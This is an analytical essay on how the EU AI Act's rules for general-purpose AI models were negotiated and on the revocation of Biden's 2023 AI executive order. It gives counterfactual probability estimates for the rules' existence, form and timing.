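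### General-purpose AI in the Council's early drafts

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, for example, so its developer had to meet strict requirements. A model that could write, translate and program had no single intended use, so it had no obvious place in the scheme.

Member states noticed the gap within months. The Council's presidency, which rotates among governments every six months, prepares the Council's drafts. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed an Article 52a that left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone used it for a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The duties would have fallen on the company that adapted the system rather than the one that built it.

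The French presidency deleted that article on 13 May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes its replacement, which gave developers of general-purpose systems some of the high-risk duties if customers might use those systems in high-risk ways. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all of the high-risk duties, according to Kohn and van Neerven's drafting history for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

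The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It left the Commission to adapt the duties to general-purpose systems later, a solution that earlier Czech drafts contained, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before, so its release can't explain why the member states decided to cover general-purpose AI. But they had agreed only that some duties should apply, not which ones.

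### Parliament's text and Spain's tiers

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Its Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the legislation and applied to every such model, regardless of its capabilities. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

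Spain, which took over the presidency that July, looked for a compromise that would concentrate the burden on a few companies. Its plan of 17 October, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), had three parts:

- All developers of foundation models would document and evaluate their models, and give information to the companies that built products on them.
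- Developers of "very capable" models would also assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to tests by outside experts whom a new AI Office had vetted, and let independent auditors check their compliance.
- Providers of general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million other users would face similar testing and risk duties.

Spain suggested identifying the very capable models by their training computation, with a threshold based on the best models experts expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer could argue that its model didn't belong in the group, and the AI Office could add a model that fell below the threshold. As a last resort, the office could suspend a model.

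Agreement on this approach seemed close after the negotiators met on 24 October. Parliament had given up its demand for identical rules for all foundation models. When Spain circulated a full draft on 5 November, the main dispute was about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

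### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models. The next day, Parliament's team walked out of a meeting with the Spanish presidency because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

Kai Zenner, who advised the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, spoke to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, five days after the walkout. He said that on the day itself he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance", but that he now put the chance of finishing it before the European elections of June 2024 back at 50 percent.

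Zenner had inside knowledge of the talks and spoke before anyone knew how they would end. But he worked for one side, and a gloomy forecast might have pushed the governments to compromise. The lower figure also reflects how he felt on the worst day of the negotiations, so the 50 percent figure is a better starting point for an estimate.

The three governments justified their late change of course by arguing that the risks of AI come from its uses, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. The weakness of this argument is that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the model. It depends on the developer for information, which even the three governments wanted developers to publish.

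They also had companies to protect. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both start-ups, feared that strict rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reports that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron and France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha had funding from the German companies SAP and Bosch and enthusiastic support from the German government.

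O was still a minister in May 2022, when the French presidency proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the law. The French government was therefore willing to sponsor such rules before France had a leading AI start-up to defend. O may not have personally supported the proposal, since a presidency is supposed to find a text that other governments can accept.

### Codes of conduct without initial sanctions

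The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical information about their models, the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

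It isn't clear how mandatory the plan would have been. Baker McKenzie (2023) describes commitments that would bind the companies that signed them, but also a duty of self-regulation for developers of every size. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) asks how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement, and objects that the plan would shift costs from a few developers to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models. The objection about costs is sound, although the post exaggerates by calling Mistral and Aleph Alpha "BigTech".

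Parliament rejected the plan. Silicon UK reported that one of its negotiators had told Politico the paper was "a declaration of war". Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly those. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether it should be enforceable.

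Parliament might still have given way. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said that the talks could perhaps resume if lawmakers left foundation models out of the text and delegated them to a future AI body, though he added that he did not want this.

### From deadlock to a deal in eleven days

The Commission offered its own compromise on 19 November, which kept the stricter tier but softened the rules and didn't mention sanctions. The negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency told Parliament it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

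Yet the draft that Spain sent to the member states the next day, in a Council of the EU note of 28 November, went further. It contained binding duties for all general-purpose models and additional ones for models with systemic risk. It turned the codes into a way for companies to show that they were meeting those duties. A company that refused to follow an approved code would have had to prove its compliance by other means.

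Spain had made large concessions, however. It had dropped the outside testers and independent auditors it proposed in October. The stricter tier now began at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order, or at 10,000 business users.

On 1 December the member states' ambassadors discussed the draft. France still opposed tough rules, but Germany and Italy were more flexible, and Spain was confident of bringing all three back, according to Table.Media.

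The final round of negotiations began on 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for the most powerful models, largely settling the dispute that had nearly wrecked the Act in November. They spent most of the remaining time on police use of AI. France also led a push for a broad national security exemption, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

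The rules on models and law enforcement were probably part of one bargain. Dragos Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, had said in November that the disputes over models, law enforcement and governance were linked and had to be solved together. Parliament was united on models, while many governments cared more about keeping their police powers. No public record shows exactly what each side traded, but the French Interior Ministry was later satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement.

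### What the final rules require

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

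The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

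| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | In the law, for all foundation models | In codes of conduct | In the law, for all general-purpose models |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None, because all models had the same duties | None | Above 10^25 operations |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Publication of bias studies | Most capable models only |
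| Independent experts | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Penalties | Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

Parliament won the main dispute of November, which was whether the rules would be legally binding. The three governments won on scope, since most developers have only the four basic duties. They also got their codes, but only as a way to meet duties that apply regardless. The clearest lasting effect of their opposition may be the absence of compulsory outside tests and audits, which Spain had proposed in October and dropped by 28 November.

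The threshold, by contrast, became stricter, falling from 10^26 in Spain's last draft to 10^25 in the final text. This tenfold cut mattered less for the leading companies than its size suggests. If training computation doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months (log2(10) × 6). A threshold of 10^26 would then have been about as demanding for the leading models of August 2025, when the duties began to apply, as 10^25 was for those of December 2023. The lower figure mainly affects developers a step behind the leaders, as Mistral was.

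### Large enough to block, but one state short

The Council can pass a law like the AI Act if at least 15 of the 27 member states vote for it and they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states representing more than 35 percent of the population. The four-state minimum prevents three large countries from blocking a law by themselves.

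In 2023 the EU had about 448 million people. Germany had about 84 million of them (19 percent), France 68 million (15 percent) and Italy 59 million (13 percent). Together they had 47 percent of the population, far more than the 35 percent needed to block the law. If these three had voted no and the other 24 states yes, the law would have had states with 53 percent of the population behind it, less than the usual 65 percent. It would still have passed, because the treaty also requires at least four states to block a law.

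GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* cites an analyst who thought the three countries could form a blocking minority. Under the four-state rule they could not do so alone, but any fourth country, even Malta, would have been enough. That country would only have had to abstain, since abstentions don't count towards either majority.

France, Germany and Italy had more power in November than the voting rule alone gave them. The Council had adopted its 2022 position unanimously, and a presidency rarely wants to outvote the EU's three largest economies on a major law. On 21 November, Table.Media expected binding model rules to fall short of a qualified majority. Spain, which held the presidency, rewrote its draft as though that were true.

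The combinations below use the same population figures, with about 2 percent for Austria and 1 percent for Slovakia.

| States that vote no or abstain | Number | Share of population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47 percent | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 4 | 49 percent | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 37 percent | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 31 percent | No |

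France could have blocked the Act without Italy more easily than without Germany. France and Italy together had 28 percent of the EU's population, and a blocking minority needed more than 35 percent. Besides Germany, only Poland or Spain was large enough to close that gap by itself, and Spain had negotiated the deal. Otherwise France and Italy would have needed several smaller countries.

### The vote of 2 February 2024

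The December deal still needed the approval of the member states' ambassadors. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, reported that French officials tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to change or even reject the text. Belgium, which by then held the presidency, refused to reopen the text, so the governments had to accept or reject it as it stood.

Austria was the most likely fourth state. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited reports that Austria and Italy also favoured less stringent rules for general-purpose models. But Austria's formal statement was about data protection and exceptions that would let the police use technologies such as facial recognition. Austria wanted stronger limits in these areas, whereas France had pushed for wider exceptions. The two countries could have rejected the text together but would have struggled to agree on a new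 one. Slovakia also had reservations, mostly about unclear terms and the use of AI outside work.

PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* describes the Act's fate as uncertain because four dissenting countries could have derailed it. The uncertainty ended on 30 January, when Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, dropped his opposition. He belonged to the liberal FDP, and his coalition partners all supported the Act. German governments usually abstain in the Council when the coalition parties disagree, so Wissing could probably have kept Germany out of the majority by holding firm.

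IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* reports that his spokesman, describing what he had asked for, mentioned a clarification about AI in medical devices, which is unrelated to foundation models. So by January the model rules no longer seem to have been a reason for Germany to block the law.

Italy dropped its objections too. It had no leading AI start-up to protect and held the G7 presidency in a year when AI was prominent on the group's agenda. The French government was divided between an economy ministry that disliked the deal and a culture ministry that wanted protection for authors and artists. France finally agreed after obtaining regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a reference to trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) describes France's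 remaining doubts as postponed to the implementation phase.

All 27 ambassadors voted yes. Parliament approved the Act in March, and the Council's final vote on 21 May was also unanimous, as Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported. The unanimous votes make the Act's passage look easier than it was, because France had little to gain from voting no alone once Germany had decided to support the Act.

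### Did OpenAI's leadership crisis matter?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, one day before the three governments circulated their paper. He returned within a week. Several people then argued that a company this unstable couldn't regulate itself. Benifei told Reuters that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", and the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, drew a similar conclusion.

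The crisis gave supporters of binding rules a vivid example. But Benifei's statement isn't evidence that anyone changed sides, because he was already leading Parliament's fight for such rules. Ten days after the dismissal, the negotiators were still deadlocked and Spain was still offering only codes of conduct. If the crisis had changed minds in Paris, Berlin or Rome, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

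Altman's firing from OpenAI may have had a slower effect. Germany was more flexible by 1 December, but it had other reasons to be. The deadline was close, for example, and experts had written to the German government on 28 November warning that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure". Internal German papers from the last week of November would confirm the effect if they gave OpenAI as a reason for the change in position. Until such evidence appears, the author estimates only a 2 to 8% chance that there would have been no deal before the elections if Altman had kept his job.

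### How the rules might have turned out differently

**ChatGPT arrives a year later.** OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a research preview and might have held it back. A delay would have mattered only if no competitor had released a similar chatbot in the meantime, and several companies had the technology to do so. The author estimates that, as of mid-2022, the chance that nothing comparable would reach the public until late 2023 was 0.1 to 0.3.

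Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have included duties for general-purpose AI, since the Council had drafted them before ChatGPT was released. The additional tier for the most capable models was less certain. It grew out of Parliament's Article 28b and Spain's attempt to narrow that article, and without a famous product, Parliament might have accepted the Council's vaguer approach. However, people had called for rules on general-purpose AI since August 2021, and even a chatbot released in November 2023 would have arrived just in time for the last negotiations. Dependence is 0.1 to 0.25 for any duties at all and 0.4 to 0.7 for the additional tier.

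**Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O have less access.** O could have taken another job, or stricter rules could have barred former ministers from lobbying on their old subjects. Either is easy to imagine but would have affected only Mistral. Aleph Alpha had powerful investors and a government that wanted a national champion. The author estimates a nearness of 0.1 to 0.25 for a world in which all three had clearly less influence.

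The rules would most plausibly have been stricter, with Spain's outside tests and audits surviving in some form. But European industry in general lobbied hard against regulating foundation models, and both governments had their own economic reasons to help domestic companies. Dependence for the absence of compulsory outside checks is therefore 0.2 to 0.45.

**Parliament could have accepted codes of conduct** in November, since Benifei had already described one way to do it. That would have been a humiliating retreat for a Parliament united on the subject, so the author puts its nearness at 0.1 to 0.3. Binding rules would then have needed a second law, and there was no obvious opportunity to pass one by 2026, when the EU was postponing AI duties. The author therefore puts dependence at 0.75 to 0.95.

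**A fourth state joins in February 2024.** This would have required Wissing to hold out and Austria or another country to vote no or abstain. But Wissing was isolated, Italy wanted to avoid a quarrel, and France and Austria had different complaints. The author puts the probability, as seen from the start of January, at 0.05 to 0.15.

A blocked vote would have sent the text back to Parliament less than three months before its last session. The negotiators might have saved it with a few concessions, such as a higher threshold. The author estimates dependence at 0.5 to 0.8 for the date and 0.25 to 0.5 for the additional tier.

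**The talks could have failed to produce a deal before the June 2024 elections.** Going by Zenner's 50 percent estimate, this was about as likely as not in mid-November. Tudorache called 6 December the last date, but Belgium could have continued the talks in January, and all the institutions wanted to finish. Still, as late as 27 November, Meyer thought the talks would probably run into 2024. The author's estimate of the probability of no deal before the elections is 0.35 to 0.6.

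The proposal would have survived, because a new Parliament can resume its predecessor's unfinished work, and Parliament and the Council both already had texts that covered general-purpose AI. But the negotiators would have started again when politicians were more worried about Europe's competitiveness, and the rules would have been easier to weaken before they were in force. Dependence is 0.15 to 0.4 for whether any duties exist by the end of 2026 and 0.3 to 0.6 for a binding additional tier.

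### Have the rules lasted?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier the Commission had published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts had drafted. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

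OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests had helped cause the crisis of 2023. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both still have to obey the law, which is the practical difference between this code and the one the three governments wanted. The safety chapter restores part of what Spain had given up by committing signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

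The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Companies that cooperated before the Commission could fine them may have done so because complying required little of them. A disputed fine, or an order to restrict a popular model, would be a much harder test of the rules.

The best evidence that the rules have political support is a 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act to reduce the burden on businesses. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Council settled its position on 13 March and agreed on most of the text with Parliament in technical meetings by 17 April (Council of the EU, 2026). Informal negotiations ended on 6 May, and member states' ambassadors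 confirmed the result a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

The EU can therefore change the Act in a few months when its institutions agree. They had a convenient opportunity to postpone enforcement of the model rules or raise the threshold, but they did neither. This may be partly because companies were still waiting for technical standards on high-risk systems, while model developers already had a code to follow. Even so, lawmakers gave relief to thousands of businesses but kept the rules that three governments had fought in 2023.

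France's main concession from February 2024, regular updates of the threshold, has not changed the figure either, but pressure to raise it will increase as models grow. The author estimates a 5% to 20% chance that the EU will repeal or suspend the additional tier by the end of 2028, and considers it much more likely that the EU will raise the threshold.

### Estimates for existence, form and date

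The ranges are the author's own. Nearness is judged as of mid-November 2023 unless the text gives another date. "Additional tier" means binding extra duties for the most capable models, adopted by lawmakers and still standing at the end of 2026.

| Outcome to explain | What changes | Nearness | Dependence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: some binding duties for general-purpose AI by the end of 2026 | ChatGPT arrives a year later | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.01–0.08 |
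| Existence: the same | No deal before the elections | 0.35–0.6 | 0.15–0.4 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Form: additional tier | ChatGPT arrives a year later | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.04–0.21 |
| Form: additional tier | Parliament accepts codes of conduct | 0.1–0.3 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Form: additional tier | A fourth state joins | 0.05–0.15 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Form: additional tier | No deal before the elections | 0.35–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.11–0.36 |
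| Form: no compulsory outside tests or audits | Companies and O have less access | 0.1–0.25 | 0.2–0.45 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Form: threshold of 10^25 | Negotiators keep 10^26 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.9–1 | 0.27–0.6 |
| Date: duties apply from August 2025 | A fourth state joins | 0.05–0.15 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Date: the same | No deal before the elections | 0.35–0.6 | 1 | 0.35–0.6 |

The threshold has a high nearness because Spain's draft set it at 10^26 ten days before the deal. Its dependence is close to 1 because models were growing so quickly that hardly anyone would later have proposed lowering it to 10^25.

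Of the three levels, the existence of the rules was the least likely to have turned out differently. Four Council presidencies and Parliament had all worked on rules for general-purpose AI, and three of those presidencies had favoured imposing duties. The date was the most likely to have changed, since a few more weeks of deadlock could have delayed the whole law until after the elections.

The additional tier lies in between. Parliament could have lost it by accepting codes of conduct or by failing to get a deal in time. The two are mutually exclusive, so their products can be added, which gives 0.19 to 0.65. The top of that range is too high because it assumes a combined nearness of 0.9, which leaves hardly any room for the deal the negotiators reached. The author's combined estimate is a 0.2 to 0.5 chance, as of mid-November 2023, that the EU would have no binding extra duties for the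 most capable models at the end of 2026.

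## The revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI

Ten days before the EU talks broke down in November 2023, President Biden imposed duties on the developers of America's most capable models through Executive Order 14110. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Would another Republican president have done the same, and how much did the revocation change?

### What the order required

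Most of the order was a list of tasks for federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. The main exception was a section that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers.

Under the 2023 order, companies that were developing or intended to develop a dual-use foundation model had to describe their training runs, say who held the model's weights and explain how they protected the training runs and weights from attack (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. NIST, the government's standards institute, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies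 had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

The order required companies to report to the government, but it gave the Commerce Department no power to stop them from releasing a model that had done badly in a test.

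Biden also told Commerce to propose rules that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked who their customers were. NIST and the Energy Department had longer deadlines of 270 days. NIST had to write its testing guidelines, and the Energy Department had to plan tools for judging whether a model could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

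### Why one signature was enough

Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act and the cloud rules on a law about economic emergencies. Both laws give the president powers but don't require anyone to collect reports on AI, so Trump could stop using those powers without changing either law. Because the cloud rules relied on emergency powers, he reported the revocation to Congress in March 2025 in a letter from the White House (2025).

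Supporters of the order saw this weakness from the start. In *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), released the day Biden signed it, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that Congress "must act on legislation to set a permanent framework". Other key lawmakers also wanted legislation to make the order's main parts last, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, but Congress passed no such law.

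A finished regulation would also have given some protection. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, after a pilot survey of companies, but had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### From a rally in Iowa to inauguration day

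About five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it on his first day back in office. He presented this as a defence of free speech, claiming that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI to protect free speech*).

The pledge became Republican Party policy the following summer. The platform committee approved it on 8 July 2024, and the national convention adopted it a week later. In the platform, the party called the order "dangerous", promised to repeal it and offered in its place AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". On 31 July, Senator Ted Cruz tried to rescind the order through an amendment to a bipartisan AI bill. The Commerce Committee blocked the amendment 14–12 along party lines, according to Communications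 Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as he had promised. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) opens with complaints about diversity programmes and open borders, which suggests that AI was not the main reason he acted so quickly.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. Fortune (2025) observed that the new order didn't specify which existing policies were holding back American AI. Trump left that to three advisers, including David Sacks, who were to review the work done under Biden's order. The text in the Federal Register also required them to help write an action plan, which the administration published that July.

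### If Harris had won

In the official results, Trump won Wisconsin by 29,397 votes, Michigan by 80,103 and Pennsylvania by 120,266. With all three states, Kamala Harris would have had exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed. About 115,000 Trump voters, roughly 0.7 percent of everyone who voted in those states, would have had to switch to her. That is a small number, but it is more than five times the roughly 21,500 switches that would have produced a tie in 2020.

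Forecasts are better evidence of nearness than these margins. In Nate Silver's final model run, Harris won 40,012 of 80,000 simulated elections. FiveThirtyEight's model also gave her about a 50 percent chance, and The Economist's gave her 56 percent. Traders on Polymarket put her chance near 40 percent. The author estimates nearness, as of the day before the vote, at 0.4 to 0.55.

Harris would almost certainly have kept the order. She had been vice-president when Biden signed it, and GZERO Media reports that the Democratic platform of 2024 called for closing the gap between the pace of innovation and "the development of rules of the road". She might have replaced the order with a new version, but that would not have ended the duties. Dependence is therefore 0.97 to 1 for a revocation by the end of January 2025. Multiplying the lower figures and then the higher ones gives

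0.4 × 0.97 ≈ 0.39

and

0.55 × 1 = 0.55.

On the eve of the election, then, the order's survival was close to a coin toss.

Even if the order had stayed in place, developers might not have still been reporting at the end of 2026. The libertarian Cato Institute had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, and a company might have made the same objection in court. Harris would also have faced a Republican Senate. But Commerce would have had almost two more years to finish its rule. For the lasting outcome, which is that no compulsory federal reporting is in force at the end of 2026, the author puts dependence at 0.6 to 0.85.

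### If another Republican had won

A change of party doesn't automatically end a president's AI policy. Biden left in force the two AI orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. Whether another Republican president would have revoked Biden's order depends on how much the party objected to its content and how much of that objection came from Trump.

Many Republicans in Congress disliked the order. Nancy Mace, who chaired the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, called it "monumentally lengthy" and said it gathered dozens of agencies into "a massive posse". Cruz said Biden's executive actions and many proposals in Congress would punish American innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*. All 12 votes for his amendment came from Republicans, even though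 the bill he tried to attach it to had a Republican co-sponsor.

But Mace, Cruz and the platform committee all spoke after Trump's promise in Iowa, and by July 2024 few Republicans had reason to contradict their nominee. Criticism from before the promise is better evidence of what another Republican president would have done. On the day Biden signed the order, technology companies and free-market groups were already saying that it could smother innovation (The Washington Times, 2023), and any Republican president would have heard from them. Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst who opposed the order himself, is quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* calling the pledge an "unsurprising backlash" against Biden's decision to act without Congress, an explanation that doesn't depend on Trump.

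Some Republicans also wanted to regulate AI. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined two senators from the Democratic caucus in a letter on AI risks, which Senator Reed's office (2024) published. Their framework included federal oversight of the most capable models and went further than Biden's reporting requirements in some respects. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination, was preparing an AI Bill of Rights for his state by December 2025, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). His plan mostly concerned children, privacy and data centres, so it is weak evidence of whether he would have kept the reporting requirements for training runs.

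None of this amounts to support for Biden's order. A president such as DeSantis would probably have revoked it and might have issued a narrower one that kept the national security reports. The author estimates dependence at 0.1 to 0.25 for a revocation by the end of 2025 and 0.3 to 0.6 for one on the first day. The first-day estimate is higher because Trump had promised that date and began his term by signing an unusually large batch of revocations. Nearness, judged from the end of October 2023, is only 0.05 to 0.15, since Trump was already far ahead in the race for the nomination.

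By these estimates, the chance of a revocation in 2025 was at most 0.03 under Harris, 0.75 to 0.9 under another Republican and close to 1 under Trump. Replacing Trump with Harris would have lowered the probability by almost 1, while replacing him with another Republican would have lowered it by 0.1 to 0.25. The effect of changing the party is far above the general range of 0.25 to 0.5 for a replacement from the other side, because the parties had taken opposite positions on this order.

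The attempt on Trump's life is harder to use as a counterfactual. On 13 July 2024, two days before the Republican convention opened, a gunman in Butler, Pennsylvania, grazed Trump's ear with a bullet. A very small change in the shot could have killed him. The delegates would then have had to find another nominee within days, and Trump had not yet announced JD Vance as his running mate. Biden, who left the race eight days after the shooting, might have stayed in it. The draft platform already included the promise to repeal the order, so a Republican winner would probably have inherited that promise, but nobody can say with any confidence who would have won. The author gives no estimate for this case.

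### If Trump had won without his technology backers

Several wealthy investors and executives supported Trump in 2024 and gained influence in his administration. Elon Musk endorsed him on the day of the shooting, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz did so three days later. Fortune (2024) wrote that Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation influenced Vance's views on AI.

The timing is evidence against crediting Musk and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz with the revocation. Trump promised it in December 2023, more than seven months before any of them endorsed him, and the Republican platform committee approved the pledge five days before the first endorsement. His backers also did not all agree about regulation, since Musk and Andreessen Horowitz had taken opposite sides on SB 1047.

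The backers may have had more influence on what came next. Sacks, a technology investor, helped lead the review of Biden's policies. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of a new order on AI security after Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He signed a nearly identical text twelve days later. The main change was that the government would get access to new models for up to 30 days before their release to other partners, instead of 90. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. The backers could therefore delay and soften the order but couldn't stop it. Both versions were voluntary, so we can't tell from this episode whether the backers had already talked Trump out of something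 compulsory.

As late as March 2024, Musk said he would not give money to either candidate. At that point, the chance that these backers would stay out was roughly even, and the chance that Trump would win without them was somewhat less than even. The author estimates nearness at 0.15 to 0.3, and dependence at 0.01 to 0.05 for the revocation and 0.05 to 0.2 for the absence of mandatory reporting at the end of 2026.

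### What ended and what survived

By January 2025 agencies had finished most of their tasks under the order. Defense One (2024) had listed two results the previous summer: guidance for agencies that used AI in sensitive areas such as government benefits, and a final rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. Another result was a memorandum of nearly 40 pages on AI and national security, which CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* says the order explicitly required.

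| Work under the order | Position on 20 January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs and tests | Pilot survey done; permanent rule proposed but unfinished | Ended, with no compulsory federal replacement |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Rule proposed but unfinished | Export licences for some remote access since November 2026 |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Finished | New version in April 2025, which kept chief AI officers and checks on "high-impact" uses |
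| Rule on discrimination in health programmes | Finished | Not cancelled by the revocation, because it is a separate regulation |
| National security memorandum | Finished | Not cancelled by the revocation, because it is a separate document |
| Testing of advanced models | AI Safety Institute at work | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The AI Safety Institute, which Cantwell credited the order with creating, could continue without it because the institute was part of NIST and tested models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to submit models to the institute after it was renamed. The Commerce Department announced in May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also submit models, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

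The main loss was therefore the duty to report. Its removal deprived officials of little information at first, because few models, if any, had reached the order's threshold of 10^26 operations by January 2025. As developers trained larger models, the government lost its right to information about more of them. Voluntary tests are only a partial substitute, since a company can choose which models to submit and can stop at any time.

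### From reports to voluntary agreements

In June 2026 the administration returned to one of the dangers Biden's order had named. Security officials worried that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos were becoming very good at finding flaws in software, and the 2023 order had required developers to report tests of that ability. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses secret tests of models' hacking skills to decide which ones count as "covered". Trump's order also bars officials from using this part of it to create a compulsory licence for new models.

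*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a sharp change. That fairly describes the administration's interest in testing, but Trump still let companies decide whether to take part.

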